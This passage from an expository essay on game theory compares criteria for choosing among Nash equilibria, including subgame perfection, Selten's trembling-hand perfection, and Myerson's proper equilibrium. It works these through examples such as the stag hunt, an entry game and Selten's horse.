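# Choosing among Nash equilibria: perfection, Pareto efficiency and robustness to imperfect opponents

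## Games with more than one equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Many games have more than one, and the equilibria of a single game can have quite different payoffs. The definition gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over another. Since about 1960, game theorists have proposed further criteria for deciding which equilibria are credible or likely, but these criteria often lead to different choices.

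### Two games and their equilibria

A game in its simplest form consists of players, a list of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan of play. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, on a scale that lets players compare uncertain prospects by their average, or expected, payoff. With two players all of this fits into a table. Row picks a row and Column picks a column, at the same time and without communicating, and each cell gives Row's payoff first and Column's second. Here is Game 1:

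| Game 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Down | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

The other game is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them to bring down, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others play. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone plays a best response. One can therefore find the equilibria in a small payoff table by checking in each cell whether either player would gain by switching alone.

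Game 1 has two pure-strategy equilibria, (Up, Left) and (Down, Right). At (Up, Left), each player gets 1 and would get 0 by switching. At (Down, Right), each player gets 2 and would still get 2 after switching, which is enough for an equilibrium because neither player gains by switching alone. The other two outcomes are not equilibria. At (Up, Right), Column gets 0 and could get 1 by switching to Left. At (Down, Left), Row gets 0 and could get 1 by switching to Up.

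(Up, Left) is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player would lose by deviating alone. At (Down, Right), a player who deviates alone gets the same payoff. Its strategies are also weakly dominated. Down is never better than Up for Row and is worse if Column plays Left, and Right is never better than Left for Column and is worse if Row plays Up. But (Down, Right) gives both players twice the payoff of (Up, Left). It is also the only Pareto-efficient outcome in the table, meaning the only one where no other outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

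The stag hunt has two strict equilibria, (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare). A hunter who switches drops from 4 to 3 at the first and from 2 to 0 at the second. At (Stag, Hare) and (Hare, Stag), either hunter would do better by matching the other, so neither is an equilibrium. Again only one outcome, (Stag, Stag), is Pareto-efficient, but this time neither hunter has a weakly dominated strategy.

The stag hunt also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's ordinary, or pure, strategies. Suppose one hunter expects the other to hunt stag with probability *p*. The average payoff is then 4*p* from Stag and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2 from Hare. These are equal when *p* = 2/3, so if both hunters choose Stag with that probability, neither can gain by changing, and each has an average payoff of 8/3. The best response is Hare when *p* is below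 2/3 and Stag when it is above.

Game 1 has no mixed equilibrium. If Row plays Up with positive probability, Column strictly prefers Left, and Row strictly prefers Up against Left, so the only equilibrium in this case is (Up, Left). If Row always plays Down, Column must always play Right in equilibrium, because otherwise Row would do better by playing Up.

Mixed strategies can look contrived, since few people make important decisions by tossing a coin. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, prefers an interpretation he credits to the economist John Harsanyi, in which the probabilities express other people's uncertainty about what a player will do. Game theorists need mixed strategies because some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so whatever the coins show, the loser would have done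 better by choosing the other side. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed.

The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium but sets no upper limit. Van Damme explains that almost all games have a finite and odd number of equilibria, and that a typical game with *k* pure equilibria has at least *k* − 1 mixed ones. The stag hunt fits this pattern, with two pure equilibria and one mixed. Game 1 has an even number of equilibria, two, because of its ties. Raising both payoffs at (Down, Right) from 2 to 2.01 makes that equilibrium strict and adds a mixed equilibrium, for a total of three. Lowering them to 1.99 leaves (Up, Left) as the only equilibrium.

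### Why several equilibria are a problem

In his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash gave a reason to expect players to reach an equilibrium. He never published the passage, but *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) quotes it in full. Nash asked what a rational prediction of rational play would look like. He required that the prediction be unique, that the players be able to work it out and use it, and that knowing it not lead any of them to act against it.

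These requirements lead almost directly to Nash equilibrium. Suppose a theory predicted (Hare, Stag) in the stag hunt. Row, who can work out the prediction, expects Column to hunt stag. Row's best response is Stag, so knowing the prediction leads Row to depart from it. The same happens with any prediction in which some player is not playing a best response. Players who know a prediction will therefore all follow it only if it is a Nash equilibrium. In the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, Eric van Damme called a theory that prescribed anything else "self-destroying".

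If a game has a unique rational prediction, that prediction is an equilibrium, but it does not follow that any given equilibrium is the rational prediction. This does not matter when a game has only one equilibrium, because there is only one candidate. The stag hunt has three, so Nash's premise that the rational prediction is unique needs a separate justification.

Even if each hunter knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on, they cannot deduce which equilibrium to play. Stag is the best choice for a hunter who expects the other to play Stag, Hare is the best choice for one who expects Hare, and either expectation is consistent with everything they know. If they aim for different equilibria, with Row playing Stag and Column playing Hare, the outcome is not an equilibrium, and Row gets nothing.

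*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) calls a game solvable only if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that players who each pick their part from a different equilibrium still end up in one. Every two-person zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, passes this test, so having several equilibria causes no problem there. The stag hunt and Game 1 both fail it. In Game 1, combining Up from one equilibrium with Right from the other gives (Up, Right), where Column would want to switch.

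In one of that paper's unsolvable examples, the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. One equilibrium pays them 1 and 2, and the other pays them 2 and 1. If they fail to coordinate, one loses 4 and the other loses 1. Pareto efficiency can't settle the choice because neither equilibrium is better for both players. Nash remarked that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" the equilibrium paying 1 and 2, but he didn't describe the tests. In the 1994 seminar, van Damme interpreted this equilibrium as the less risky of the two, an idea that Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had by then formalized as risk dominance.

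Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, recounts that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their classic 1957 book on game theory, rejected Nash equilibrium as a guide to how one ought to play because it gives no clear advice in games with several equilibria. They were more willing to accept it as a description of where trial and error might lead. Nash's thesis had offered a similar idea as a second justification for equilibrium. Large numbers of people play the same game repeatedly, learn from experience which strategies do well, and need not understand the game. On that account, a population's history can determine which equilibrium it reaches, without anyone having to deduce it.

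Hu and Kaneko (2026), in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, describe this limit more sympathetically. They model two players who know the payoffs, reason without error, and predict each other by simulating each other's reasoning. Such players reach definite choices when the game has a single equilibrium or when its equilibria are interchangeable. In other games they need further information that points to one equilibrium. It might be a feature of the payoffs, such as one equilibrium being better for everybody, or it might come from outside the payoff table, as when past play has made one equilibrium stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. Hu and Kaneko regard the need for this information as a limit on what reasoning from payoffs alone can settle, not as a failure of Nash's theory.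 That seems the fairest description, though it doesn't help the hunters choose.

### Refinement and selection

Besides multiplicity, another complaint about Nash equilibrium is that some equilibria look unreasonable even on their own. This is easiest to see in games where players move in turn, which game theorists draw as trees. At each branching point, one player chooses among the branches, which represent the possible moves, and each endpoint lists the payoffs. If a player cannot tell which of several points the game has reached, those points form a single information set, and the player must make the same choice at all of them. In the tree for Game 1, Row moves first and Column then moves without having seen Row's choice. A strategy specifies a move at every point where the player might have to choose, including points that actual play never reaches.

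Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, discuss a game tree with two moves. Player 1 can end the game at once, in which case player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 5, or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 then chooses between an outcome that pays 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2 and an outcome that pays 0 to both. In one equilibrium, player 1 passes the move and player 2 chooses the first outcome. In another, player 2 plans to choose the second outcome and player 1, expecting this, ends the game. Player 1 is playing a best response, since 2 is better than 0. Player 2 is too, because the plan is never carried out and so doesn't affect player 2's payoff. But player 1 has good reason to doubt the plan, because if player 2 did get the move, carrying out the plan would mean getting 0 instead of 1.

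Arguments of this kind led Selten, from 1965 on, to look for refinements, which are conditions that rule out some Nash equilibria as not credible. Several equilibria may remain, and choosing one of them is a different task, called equilibrium selection. The central work on selection is Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book. Hillas and Kohlberg insist on keeping refinement and selection apart. In their example, two players get 10 each if they match on one pair of strategies, 1 each if they match on the other, and nothing otherwise. They grant that the equilibrium with payoff 1 is unintuitive, but hold that it is entirely self-enforcing, because a player who expects it does best by playing their part in it.

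The same is true of (Hare, Hare), and of every strict equilibrium of a finite game. Many refinements test whether equilibrium strategies are still best responses when players make mistakes, known as trembles, that become ever rarer. Let *d* be the smallest amount that any player would lose by deviating alone from a strict equilibrium, and let *M* be the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. If a player's opponents make mistakes with total probability *ε*, the expected payoff of each of that player's strategies changes by at most *εM*. The equilibrium strategy therefore still does better than every alternative as long as 2*εM* is smaller than *d*. Since *d* is fixed and positive, the equilibrium strategies remain best responses whatever form the mistakes take, provided they are rare enough.

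Suppose the other hunter in the stag hunt takes the unintended action one time in a hundred. A hunter who expects Stag gets 3.96 from Stag and 2.99 from Hare. A hunter who expects Hare gets 2.01 from Hare and 0.04 from Stag. Both equilibria pass this test comfortably and would pass any other test of this type, so we can't use such tests to choose between them. Small mistakes matter in Game 1 because the tie at (Down, Right) leaves no margin.

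Theorists have proposed three broad families of criteria for choosing among equilibria. Perfection and related criteria test whether an equilibrium survives when every player may, with a very small probability, do something unintended. Pareto efficiency criteria test whether all the players, or some coalition of them, could do better together at a different outcome. Robustness criteria measure how well an equilibrium strategy performs against opponents who fall short of a best response by an amount that does not shrink to zero.

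## Perfection: equilibria that survive small mistakes

### Empty threats

A firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 4. If it enters, the incumbent can start a price war, which gives the entrant −1 and the incumbent 1, or accommodate the entrant, which gives the entrant 1 and the incumbent 2. In *Modeling strategic behavior*, Mailath (2023) uses this game to introduce credible threats. The incumbent's strategies in the payoff table are plans for what to do if the entrant comes in.

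| Entry game | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Enter | −1, 1 | 1, 2 |

The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, (Enter, Accommodate) and (Stay out, Fight). The second is an equilibrium because entering would lower the entrant's payoff from 0 to −1, and the incumbent gets 4 whatever it plans, since it never has to act. But the threat to fight is empty, like player 2's plan in Hillas and Kohlberg's game, because once the entrant is in the market, a price war would give the incumbent 1 less than accommodating.

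Backward induction finds the credible equilibrium by solving the game from its last decision to its first. At the last decision, the incumbent accommodates because that gives it 2 rather than 1. With that decision replaced by its payoffs, the entrant gets 1 from entering and 0 from staying out, so it enters. If every player can see all earlier moves, this procedure always finds at least one equilibrium and, for almost all payoffs, exactly one.

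If the incumbent could commit to fighting before the entrant moves, the entrant would stay out and the incumbent would get 4 instead of 2. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, advises modellers who believe in such a commitment to add it to the game as an earlier move, rather than accept equilibria that depend on empty threats. This lets the modeller allow some commitments and not others.

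In 1965 Selten extended backward induction to games in which players cannot see every earlier move. A subgame is a part of the tree that could be a game on its own. It starts at a single point, where the player to move knows exactly what has happened so far, and it includes everything that can follow. If it contains one point of an information set, it must contain them all. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the entry game, the incumbent's decision is a one-player subgame whose only equilibrium is Accommodate, so (Stay out, Fight) is not subgame perfect.

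This works well as long as the tree has enough subgames. Mailath compares two trees that both lead to this payoff table:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Top | −1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |

In the first tree, player 1 decides whether to stop or continue. After continuing, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, and player 2 chooses left or right without seeing which. Everything after the decision to continue is a subgame. In it, Bottom gives player 1 1 more than Top whatever player 2 does, so player 1 chooses Bottom, and player 2's best response is right. Player 1 therefore continues and gets 5 instead of stopping and getting 2. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

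In the second tree, player 1 chooses among Stop, Top and Bottom in a single move. After Top or Bottom, player 2 moves without knowing which of them player 1 chose. Player 2's information set contains two points, so no subgame can start there. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. One of them is (Stop, left), where player 1 stops because player 2 plans to play left, and player 2 never has to carry out that plan. Playing left makes sense only if player 2 thinks Top more likely than Bottom, although Top is always worse for player 1. Subgame perfection therefore no longer rules out this implausible equilibrium once two of player 1's decisions are merged into one.

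Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Equilibrium Refinements* that games in which players have private information have no subgames apart from the game itself, so subgame perfection rules out no Nash equilibria in them.

### Selten's definition

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, conceded that his earlier use of the word "perfect" had been "premature". He renamed the 1965 concept subgame perfection and gave the old name to a stricter one. The problem is that a bad plan doesn't lower a player's payoff if it applies only at points in the game tree that play never reaches. Selten solved this by assuming that players sometimes make mistakes, so that play could reach every point.

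The definition has three steps.

1. Perturb the game. At each information set, the player has a small probability *ε* of what Selten called "momentary insanity". When this happens, some unspecified psychological mechanism picks the action, and every available action has a positive chance. If the player intends to choose an action with probability *s*, and the mechanism picks it with probability *σ*, the player actually takes it with probability (1 − *ε*)*s* + *εσ*. Every action therefore has a minimum probability, *εσ*, below which it cannot fall.
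2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game. Each player does as well as possible given these minimum probabilities and the others' mistakes.
3. Let the minimum probabilities shrink to zero and follow the equilibria of the perturbed games. If they converge, the strategies they converge to are a perfect equilibrium of the original game.

A simpler test gives the same answer. A strategy is fully mixed if it gives every action a positive probability. For a game in a payoff table, a set of strategies is a perfect equilibrium if some sequence of fully mixed strategies converges to it and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the others' strategies at every step of the sequence.

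The two versions agree. In each equilibrium of a perturbed game, a player gives an action more than its minimum probability only if that action is a best response to what the others actually do. In a sequence of such equilibria with shrinking minimums, an action that keeps a positive probability in the limit must eventually lie above its minimum, so from then on it is a best response. The limiting strategy uses only such actions and therefore passes the simpler test. Conversely, suppose a sequence of fully mixed strategies passes the test. For each action that the equilibrium does not use, we can set the minimum equal to the action's probability in the sequence, and we can give the other actions still smaller minimums. Then only best responses have probabilities above their minimums, so the fully mixed strategies are equilibria of perturbed games.

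An equilibrium is perfect if at least one sequence of rare mistakes would justify it, even if others would not.

Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium. In a perturbed game, each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set of mixed strategies, and the player's expected payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities. Nash's existence proof relies on these properties, so each perturbed game has an equilibrium. If we choose one equilibrium from each game in a sequence whose minimum probabilities go to zero, some subsequence of these equilibria converges, because the set of all strategy combinations is closed and bounded. The limit is perfect by definition. It is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so the limit of best responses in the perturbed games is a best response in the original game.

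### Game 1 and weakly dominated strategies

In Game 1, consider Row's position at (Down, Right). If Column intends Right but plays Left by mistake with probability *ε*, Row's expected payoffs are

- Up: 2(1 − *ε*) + 1 · *ε* = 2 − *ε*
- Down: 2(1 − *ε*) + 0 · *ε* = 2 − 2*ε*

Up is better by *ε* for every positive *ε*, so no sequence of mistakes can make Down a best response. By symmetry, the same is true of Right, so (Down, Right) is not perfect.

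At (Up, Left), if Column plays Right by mistake with probability *ε*, Row gets 1 + *ε* from Up and 2*ε* from Down, so Up remains better for any *ε* below 1. If each player must use each action with probability at least *ε*, with *ε* below one half, the perturbed game has exactly one equilibrium, in which Row plays Up and Column plays Left, each with probability 1 − *ε*. As *ε* goes to zero, this converges to (Up, Left), the only perfect equilibrium of Game 1. It pays each player 1, while the equilibrium that is not perfect pays each player 2.

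Perfection rules out none of the equilibria in the stag hunt. Both pure equilibria are strict and therefore perfect. The mixed equilibrium is also perfect, because both hunters already use both actions, so the equilibrium itself can serve as every step of the sequence. Wolitzky observes that perfection can reject an equilibrium only if some player has another equally good response and some opponent leaves at least one action unused. This is unusual in payoff tables with arbitrary numbers but typical of games where players move in turn, because all plans for a point that play never reaches give the same payoff. In the entry game, for example, if the entrant comes in by mistake with probability *ε*, the incumbent gets 4 − 3*ε* from Fight and 4 − 2*ε* from Accommodate.

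In a two-player game, a Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy, so perfection can be checked without looking for sequences. A weakly dominated strategy is never a best response to a fully mixed opponent, because every case then has some probability, including the one where it does worse than the strategy that dominates it. The converse uses a lemma that Mailath gives for two-player games, that any strategy that is not weakly dominated is a best response to some fully mixed strategy of the opponent. Row's equilibrium strategy is then a best response both to Column's equilibrium strategy and to some fully mixed strategy *m*, and so to any mixture of the two. If Column plays the equilibrium strategy with probability 1 − *ε* and *m* with probability *ε*, the resulting strategy is fully mixed and converges to the equilibrium strategy as *ε* shrinks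 to zero. Doing the same for the other player gives the sequence that the test requires.

With three players this fails. Suppose players 2 and 3 each have one action that is always better for them, so that they will choose it unless they make a mistake. Player 1 chooses between *T* and *B*, with these payoffs:

| Player 1's payoff | No mistake | Only player 2 errs | Only player 3 errs | Both err |
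|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *B* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*B* is a best response when nobody errs, and it is not weakly dominated, because it is better than *T* if both opponents err. But if the opponents err independently, each with a small probability *ε*, exactly one of them errs with probability about 2*ε* and both do with probability *ε*². *T* is then better, so the equilibrium with *B* is not perfect. If the opponents tended to err together, say because both had misread the same instruction, *B* could be the right choice. An undominated equilibrium can thus fail to be perfect because Selten assumes that different players' mistakes are independent. Van Damme notes that, with any number of players, a strategy is undominated exactly when it is a best response to some fully mixed, possibly correlated behaviour of the opponents.

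Perfection is also stricter than subgame perfection in games where everyone sees every move. In Rasmusen's Tremble Game, Smith either stays out or goes in, which lets Jones choose between Up and Down. Jones prefers Up, and if Jones plays Up, Smith gets the same from going in as from staying out. Going in is therefore part of a subgame perfect equilibrium. But if Jones might choose Down by mistake, Smith is better off staying out, and does so in the only perfect equilibrium. Smith's going in would have been better for Jones and, if Jones played Up, no worse for Smith.

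### Selten's horse

Selten's best-known example has three players and a game tree shaped a little like a horse. Player 1 can drop or pass. If player 1 passes, player 2 can also drop or pass. If both pass, the game ends. If either drops, player 3 chooses between *A* and *B*, knowing that somebody dropped but not who.

| | Player 3 chooses *A* | Player 3 chooses *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 drops | 3, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
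| Player 1 passes, player 2 drops | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Both pass | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one kind, player 1 drops, player 3 chooses *A*, and the payoffs are 3, 3 and 2. Player 2 never moves, but player 2's plan determines what player 1 would get by passing. If player 2 plans to pass with probability *q*, player 1 expects 4 − 3*q* from passing and 3 from dropping, so player 1 drops only if *q* is at least 1/3. In the other kind, players 1 and 2 both pass, all three players get 1, and player 3 plans to choose *B* with probability at least 3/4. If player 3 planned to choose *A* with probability greater than 1/4, player 2 would drop.

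The tree's only subgame is the whole game. A subgame starting at player 2's decision would have to include player 3's information set, which also contains the point that play reaches when player 1 drops. Both kinds of equilibrium are therefore subgame perfect.

Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025), in *Taming selten's horse with impulse response*, explain what is wrong with the equilibria in which player 1 drops. Suppose the players regard one of these equilibria as the rational way to play, but player 2 nevertheless gets the move. Player 1 must have passed, contrary to what player 2 believed. If player 2 still expects player 3 to choose *A*, player 2 expects to get 4 by dropping and 1 by passing. The equilibrium requires player 2 to pass at least a third of the time, which no rational player with these expectations would do.

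Under the tremble test, player 1 sometimes passes by mistake, so player 2 sometimes has to move. Whenever player 3 chooses *A* with probability close to 1, dropping gives player 2 close to 4, and passing is never a best response for player 2. So none of these equilibria is perfect.

For the equilibria in which players 1 and 2 both pass, suppose that every player must use every action with probability at least *ε*. Player 1 drops with probability *ε*. If player 2 dropped equally rarely, player 3 would think it about equally likely that either had dropped and would prefer *A*, which would give player 2 a reason to drop deliberately. In the perturbed game's equilibrium, player 2 drops with probability 2*ε*/(1 − *ε*), slightly above the minimum. Player 3 then thinks player 2 is twice as likely as player 1 to have dropped, so the expected payoff is 2 × 1/3 from *A* and 1 × 2/3 from *B*, and player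 3 is willing to mix. Player 2 is willing to drop more often than the minimum only if dropping and passing give the same payoff, which requires player 3 to choose *B* with probability 3/4. As *ε* shrinks to zero, the probability that players 1 and 2 pass approaches 1, and player 3 still chooses *B* with probability 3/4. The equilibria in which player 3 is more likely to choose *B* are also perfect, but they need player 2's mistakes to be about twice as frequent as player 1's.

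As in Game 1, every player does better at the equilibrium that perfection rejects, where the payoffs are 3, 3 and 2 instead of 1, 1 and 1. Perfection rejects it because player 2 could do even better if given the move, and player 1, knowing this, would pass.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed sequential equilibrium, another way to handle such games. It specifies both the players' strategies and what each player believes at each information set about how play got there. The beliefs must be limits of those that fully mixed strategies would produce, and every player must do best given those beliefs. Van Damme reports that for almost all payoffs the sequential and perfect equilibria of a tree coincide. They can differ when payoffs tie, because a perfect equilibrium requires the best choices even while players still make small mistakes, whereas a sequential equilibrium requires them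 only in the limit, when the mistakes have disappeared. Both equilibria of Game 1 are sequential.

### The payoff table and the game tree

Selten's test may give different answers when applied to a game tree and to the payoff table that summarizes it. Selten thought the table inadequate because it does not show which equilibria are subgame perfect. He instead used the agent normal form, a table with a separate player, or agent, for each information set. All the agents of one original player share that player's payoffs, but a mistake by one agent does not affect whether the next agent makes one.

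In Mailath's table with Stop, Top and Bottom, neither Stop nor left is weakly dominated, so (Stop, left) is perfect by the two-player result. It survives mistakes in which player 1 plays Top by accident more often than Bottom. Such mistakes cannot occur in the tree where player 1 first decides whether to continue. If player 1 continues by accident, the agent who then chooses between Top and Bottom still intends Bottom, so playing Top requires a second accident. As mistakes become rare, Bottom therefore becomes much more likely than Top, player 2 chooses right, and (Stop, left) is not perfect there.

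An equilibrium can also be perfect in the tree and not in the table. In an example from van Damme, player 1 can make the last move or leave it to player 2. If player 2 makes it, the right choice gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 2. If player 1 makes it, the right choice gives both 1. The wrong choice gives both 0 in either case. Suppose player 2 errs with probability *ε* and player 1 errs at the last move with probability *δ*. Leaving the move to player 2 is then worth 1 − *ε* to player 1, and keeping it is worth 1 − *δ*. If player 1 is more likely to err than player 2, leaving the move to player 2 is the better choice, and it is part of a perfect equilibrium of the tree.

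In the payoff table, keeping the move and choosing correctly is a single strategy that guarantees 1. Leaving the move to player 2 gives at most 1 and possibly 0, so it is weakly dominated, and no perfect equilibrium of the table includes it. The table and tree versions of perfection differ on whether rational players should allow for their own future mistakes. In the tree version they do, so its equilibria can contain weakly dominated strategies, as Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*. In van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, players allow only for the mistakes of others. The table and tree versions can even have no equilibria in common. Jean-François Mertens constructed a game whose table has an equilibrium in dominant strategies that is not perfect in the tree.

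### What Selten assumed about mistakes

Van Damme presents Selten's trembles as a way to define full rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality. Selten did not offer them as a description of how people go wrong. A theory of rational play has to specify what players would do after a move that no rational player would make. That question has no clear meaning if such moves are impossible, but if they are only very unlikely, players can update their beliefs and maximize expected payoffs as usual. Philip Reny later similarly concluded that one cannot develop a theory of rational behaviour in a setting that leaves no room for irrational behaviour.

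This defence explains why the mistakes must vanish. With a fixed error rate, the theory would describe fallible players, and its predictions would depend on the rate. But taking the limit means that a tiny difference in payoffs can determine whether an equilibrium is perfect. If both payoffs at (Down, Right) in Game 1 are 2, an error rate of one in a million makes Up better than Down. If they are 2.01, the equilibrium is strict and therefore perfect, but Row prefers Down only if Column errs with probability below 0.01/1.01, or slightly less than 1 percent. A Row player who expects Column to err one time in fifty should therefore play Up in both versions, even though (Down, Right) is perfect in the second.

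The assumption that mistakes are independent is harder to defend. It lets players treat every unexpected move as an accident that has no bearing on later behaviour. Selten showed in 1978 that this can lead to strange predictions, using a game in which a chain store with branches in several towns faces a different potential entrant in each, one after another, and everyone sees what happened before. In the last town the company has no reason to fight, because no later entrant is left to deter. The last entrant will therefore come in whatever happened earlier, so the company has no reason to fight in the town before that either, and so on back to the first. Backward induction thus predicts that every entrant comes in and the company never fights. Most people expect the company to fight in the first few towns to scare off the rest. But if mistakes are independent, an entrant who has seen the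 company fight ten times would have to regard those fights as ten unrelated mistakes.

Selten concluded that a theory of perfect rationality may be of limited use for predicting what people do. Kreps and Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, instead changed the game by giving the company a small chance of preferring to fight. An entrant who sees a fight then has grounds for expecting another, so even a company that dislikes price wars has reason to start them while many towns remain. Robert Rosenthal drew a more radical conclusion from the same example. He argued that players in such games should assign their own probabilities to every later choice and reason backwards from those, as in a one-person decision problem, instead of looking for an equilibrium. Under this proposal a player may well treat past moves as evidence about future ones, as people usually do.

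In Selten's model, the probability of a mistake is also unrelated to how much it lowers the player's payoff. It does not depend on what the player intended, and the unspecified mechanism behind mistakes can favour any action, including a disastrous one. This keeps psychological assumptions to a minimum, but it leaves the analyst free to choose whatever mistakes would support a given equilibrium. The case for (Stop, left) in Mailath's table depends on player 1 choosing Top by mistake more often than Bottom, even though Top's payoff is always 1 lower. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium excludes (Stop, left) because it requires worse mistakes to be far rarer.

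## Which mistakes are likely

In Mailath's table, Top is strictly dominated by Bottom, meaning that Bottom gives player 1 more whatever player 2 does. If we delete Top, left becomes weakly dominated for player 2, and the only perfect equilibrium is (Bottom, right). Adding Top, which player 1 would never choose, therefore makes a second equilibrium, (Stop, left), perfect. Van Damme lists this among the deficiencies that Roger Myerson wanted to remove with proper equilibrium.

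### A three-by-three game

Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, gave an example in which both players get the same payoff in every cell:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| M | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| B | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

Without B and R, the game would have two equilibria, (T, L) and (M, C). Only (T, L) would be perfect, because M and C would be weakly dominated. M weakly dominates B, doing better unless Column plays R, and C weakly dominates R in the same way. Adding B and R creates a third equilibrium, (B, R), which is not perfect because its strategies are weakly dominated, but it also makes (M, C) perfect. Against R, T gives Row −9 and M gives −7, so a Row player who worries about R now has a reason to choose M.

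Suppose Column intends C but plays L by mistake with probability *l* and R with probability *r*. Row's expected payoffs are

- T: *l* − 9*r*
- M: −7*r*

T is better than M for Row only if *l* is greater than 2*r*, meaning that L is more than twice as likely a mistake as R. Selten's definition puts no limit on this ratio. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, gives each mistake the same probability *ε*, so Row gets −8*ε* from T and −7*ε* from M. M is then Row's best response and, by symmetry, C is Column's, so (M, C) is perfect.

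Equal probabilities are hard to believe here, though. If Row plays M, Column loses nothing by playing L instead of C, but loses 7 by playing R.

Myerson's definition takes this difference into account. For a small positive number *ε*, a set of fully mixed strategies is *ε*-proper if, whenever one of a player's strategies gives a lower payoff than another against what the others play, the player uses the worse one at most *ε* times as often as the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of *ε*-proper strategies as *ε* goes to zero. If *ε* is one in a thousand, a player's second-best strategy has a probability of at most one in a thousand, the third-best at most one in a million, and so on.

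(M, C) is not proper. When Row almost always plays M, R gives Column about −7 and L gives about 0, so *r* can be at most *εl*. If *ε* is below one half, *l* is more than twice *r*, and T is strictly better than M for Row. But then Row can play M at most *ε* times as often as T, so the probability of M cannot be close to 1. Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium is perfect, so (T, L) must be the only proper equilibrium of this game.

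If each player has only two strategies, a player who intends one of them can make only one mistake, so there is no other mistake to compare it with. Perfect and proper equilibria then coincide, so properness rules out no perfect equilibria in Game 1 or the stag hunt.

### Do costly mistakes have to be rarer?

Myerson's reason for the assumption was that players try harder to prevent mistakes that would lower their payoffs more. Such a tendency is plausible, but properness requires much more. Fudenberg and He (2017) point out in *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium* that the worse of two mistakes becomes infinitely less likely than the other in the limit, however small the difference in payoff.

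The three-by-three game doesn't need such a strong assumption, since any ratio above two is enough to rule out (M, C). In other games the result depends on it. Suppose Column might mistakenly play Y, which would lower Column's payoff by 1, or Z, which would lower it by 1.01. Row has two replies that do equally well if Column makes no mistake. The first is better by 1 if Column plays Y, and the second is better by 1,000 if Column plays Z. Properness requires the first reply, because it treats Z as vanishingly rare compared with Y. A Row player who thinks Z is even a hundredth as likely as Y should choose the second.

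Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2017), in *Fall back proper equilibrium*, object that Myerson ranks mistakes by how much they reduce the player's payoff but doesn't explain why players' errors should follow the ranking. Van Damme studied a control-cost model, in which players can make mistakes less likely through effort, and found that it doesn't justify properness. Fudenberg and He note that when control costs are well-behaved, the probabilities of all mistakes are of the same order, so more harmful mistakes are less frequent, but not infinitely less frequent.

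Kleppe and colleagues offer a justification in which nobody makes mistakes. Each action is independently unavailable with the same small probability *ε*, and players rank all their actions in advance. They then play their first choice with probability 1 − *ε*, their second with probability about *ε*, and their third with probability about *ε*². Players rank better actions higher, so each worse action is rarer by a factor of *ε*. In the three-by-three game, a Column player whose first choice was C would rank L second and R third, and Row would then prefer T.

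Every equilibrium that passes this test is proper, and in two-player games every proper equilibrium passes it. The argument supports properness when people have planned what to do if an option fails. It is less convincing for ordinary slips, since someone who presses the wrong key is not turning to a planned backup.

### Beliefs at points that play does not reach

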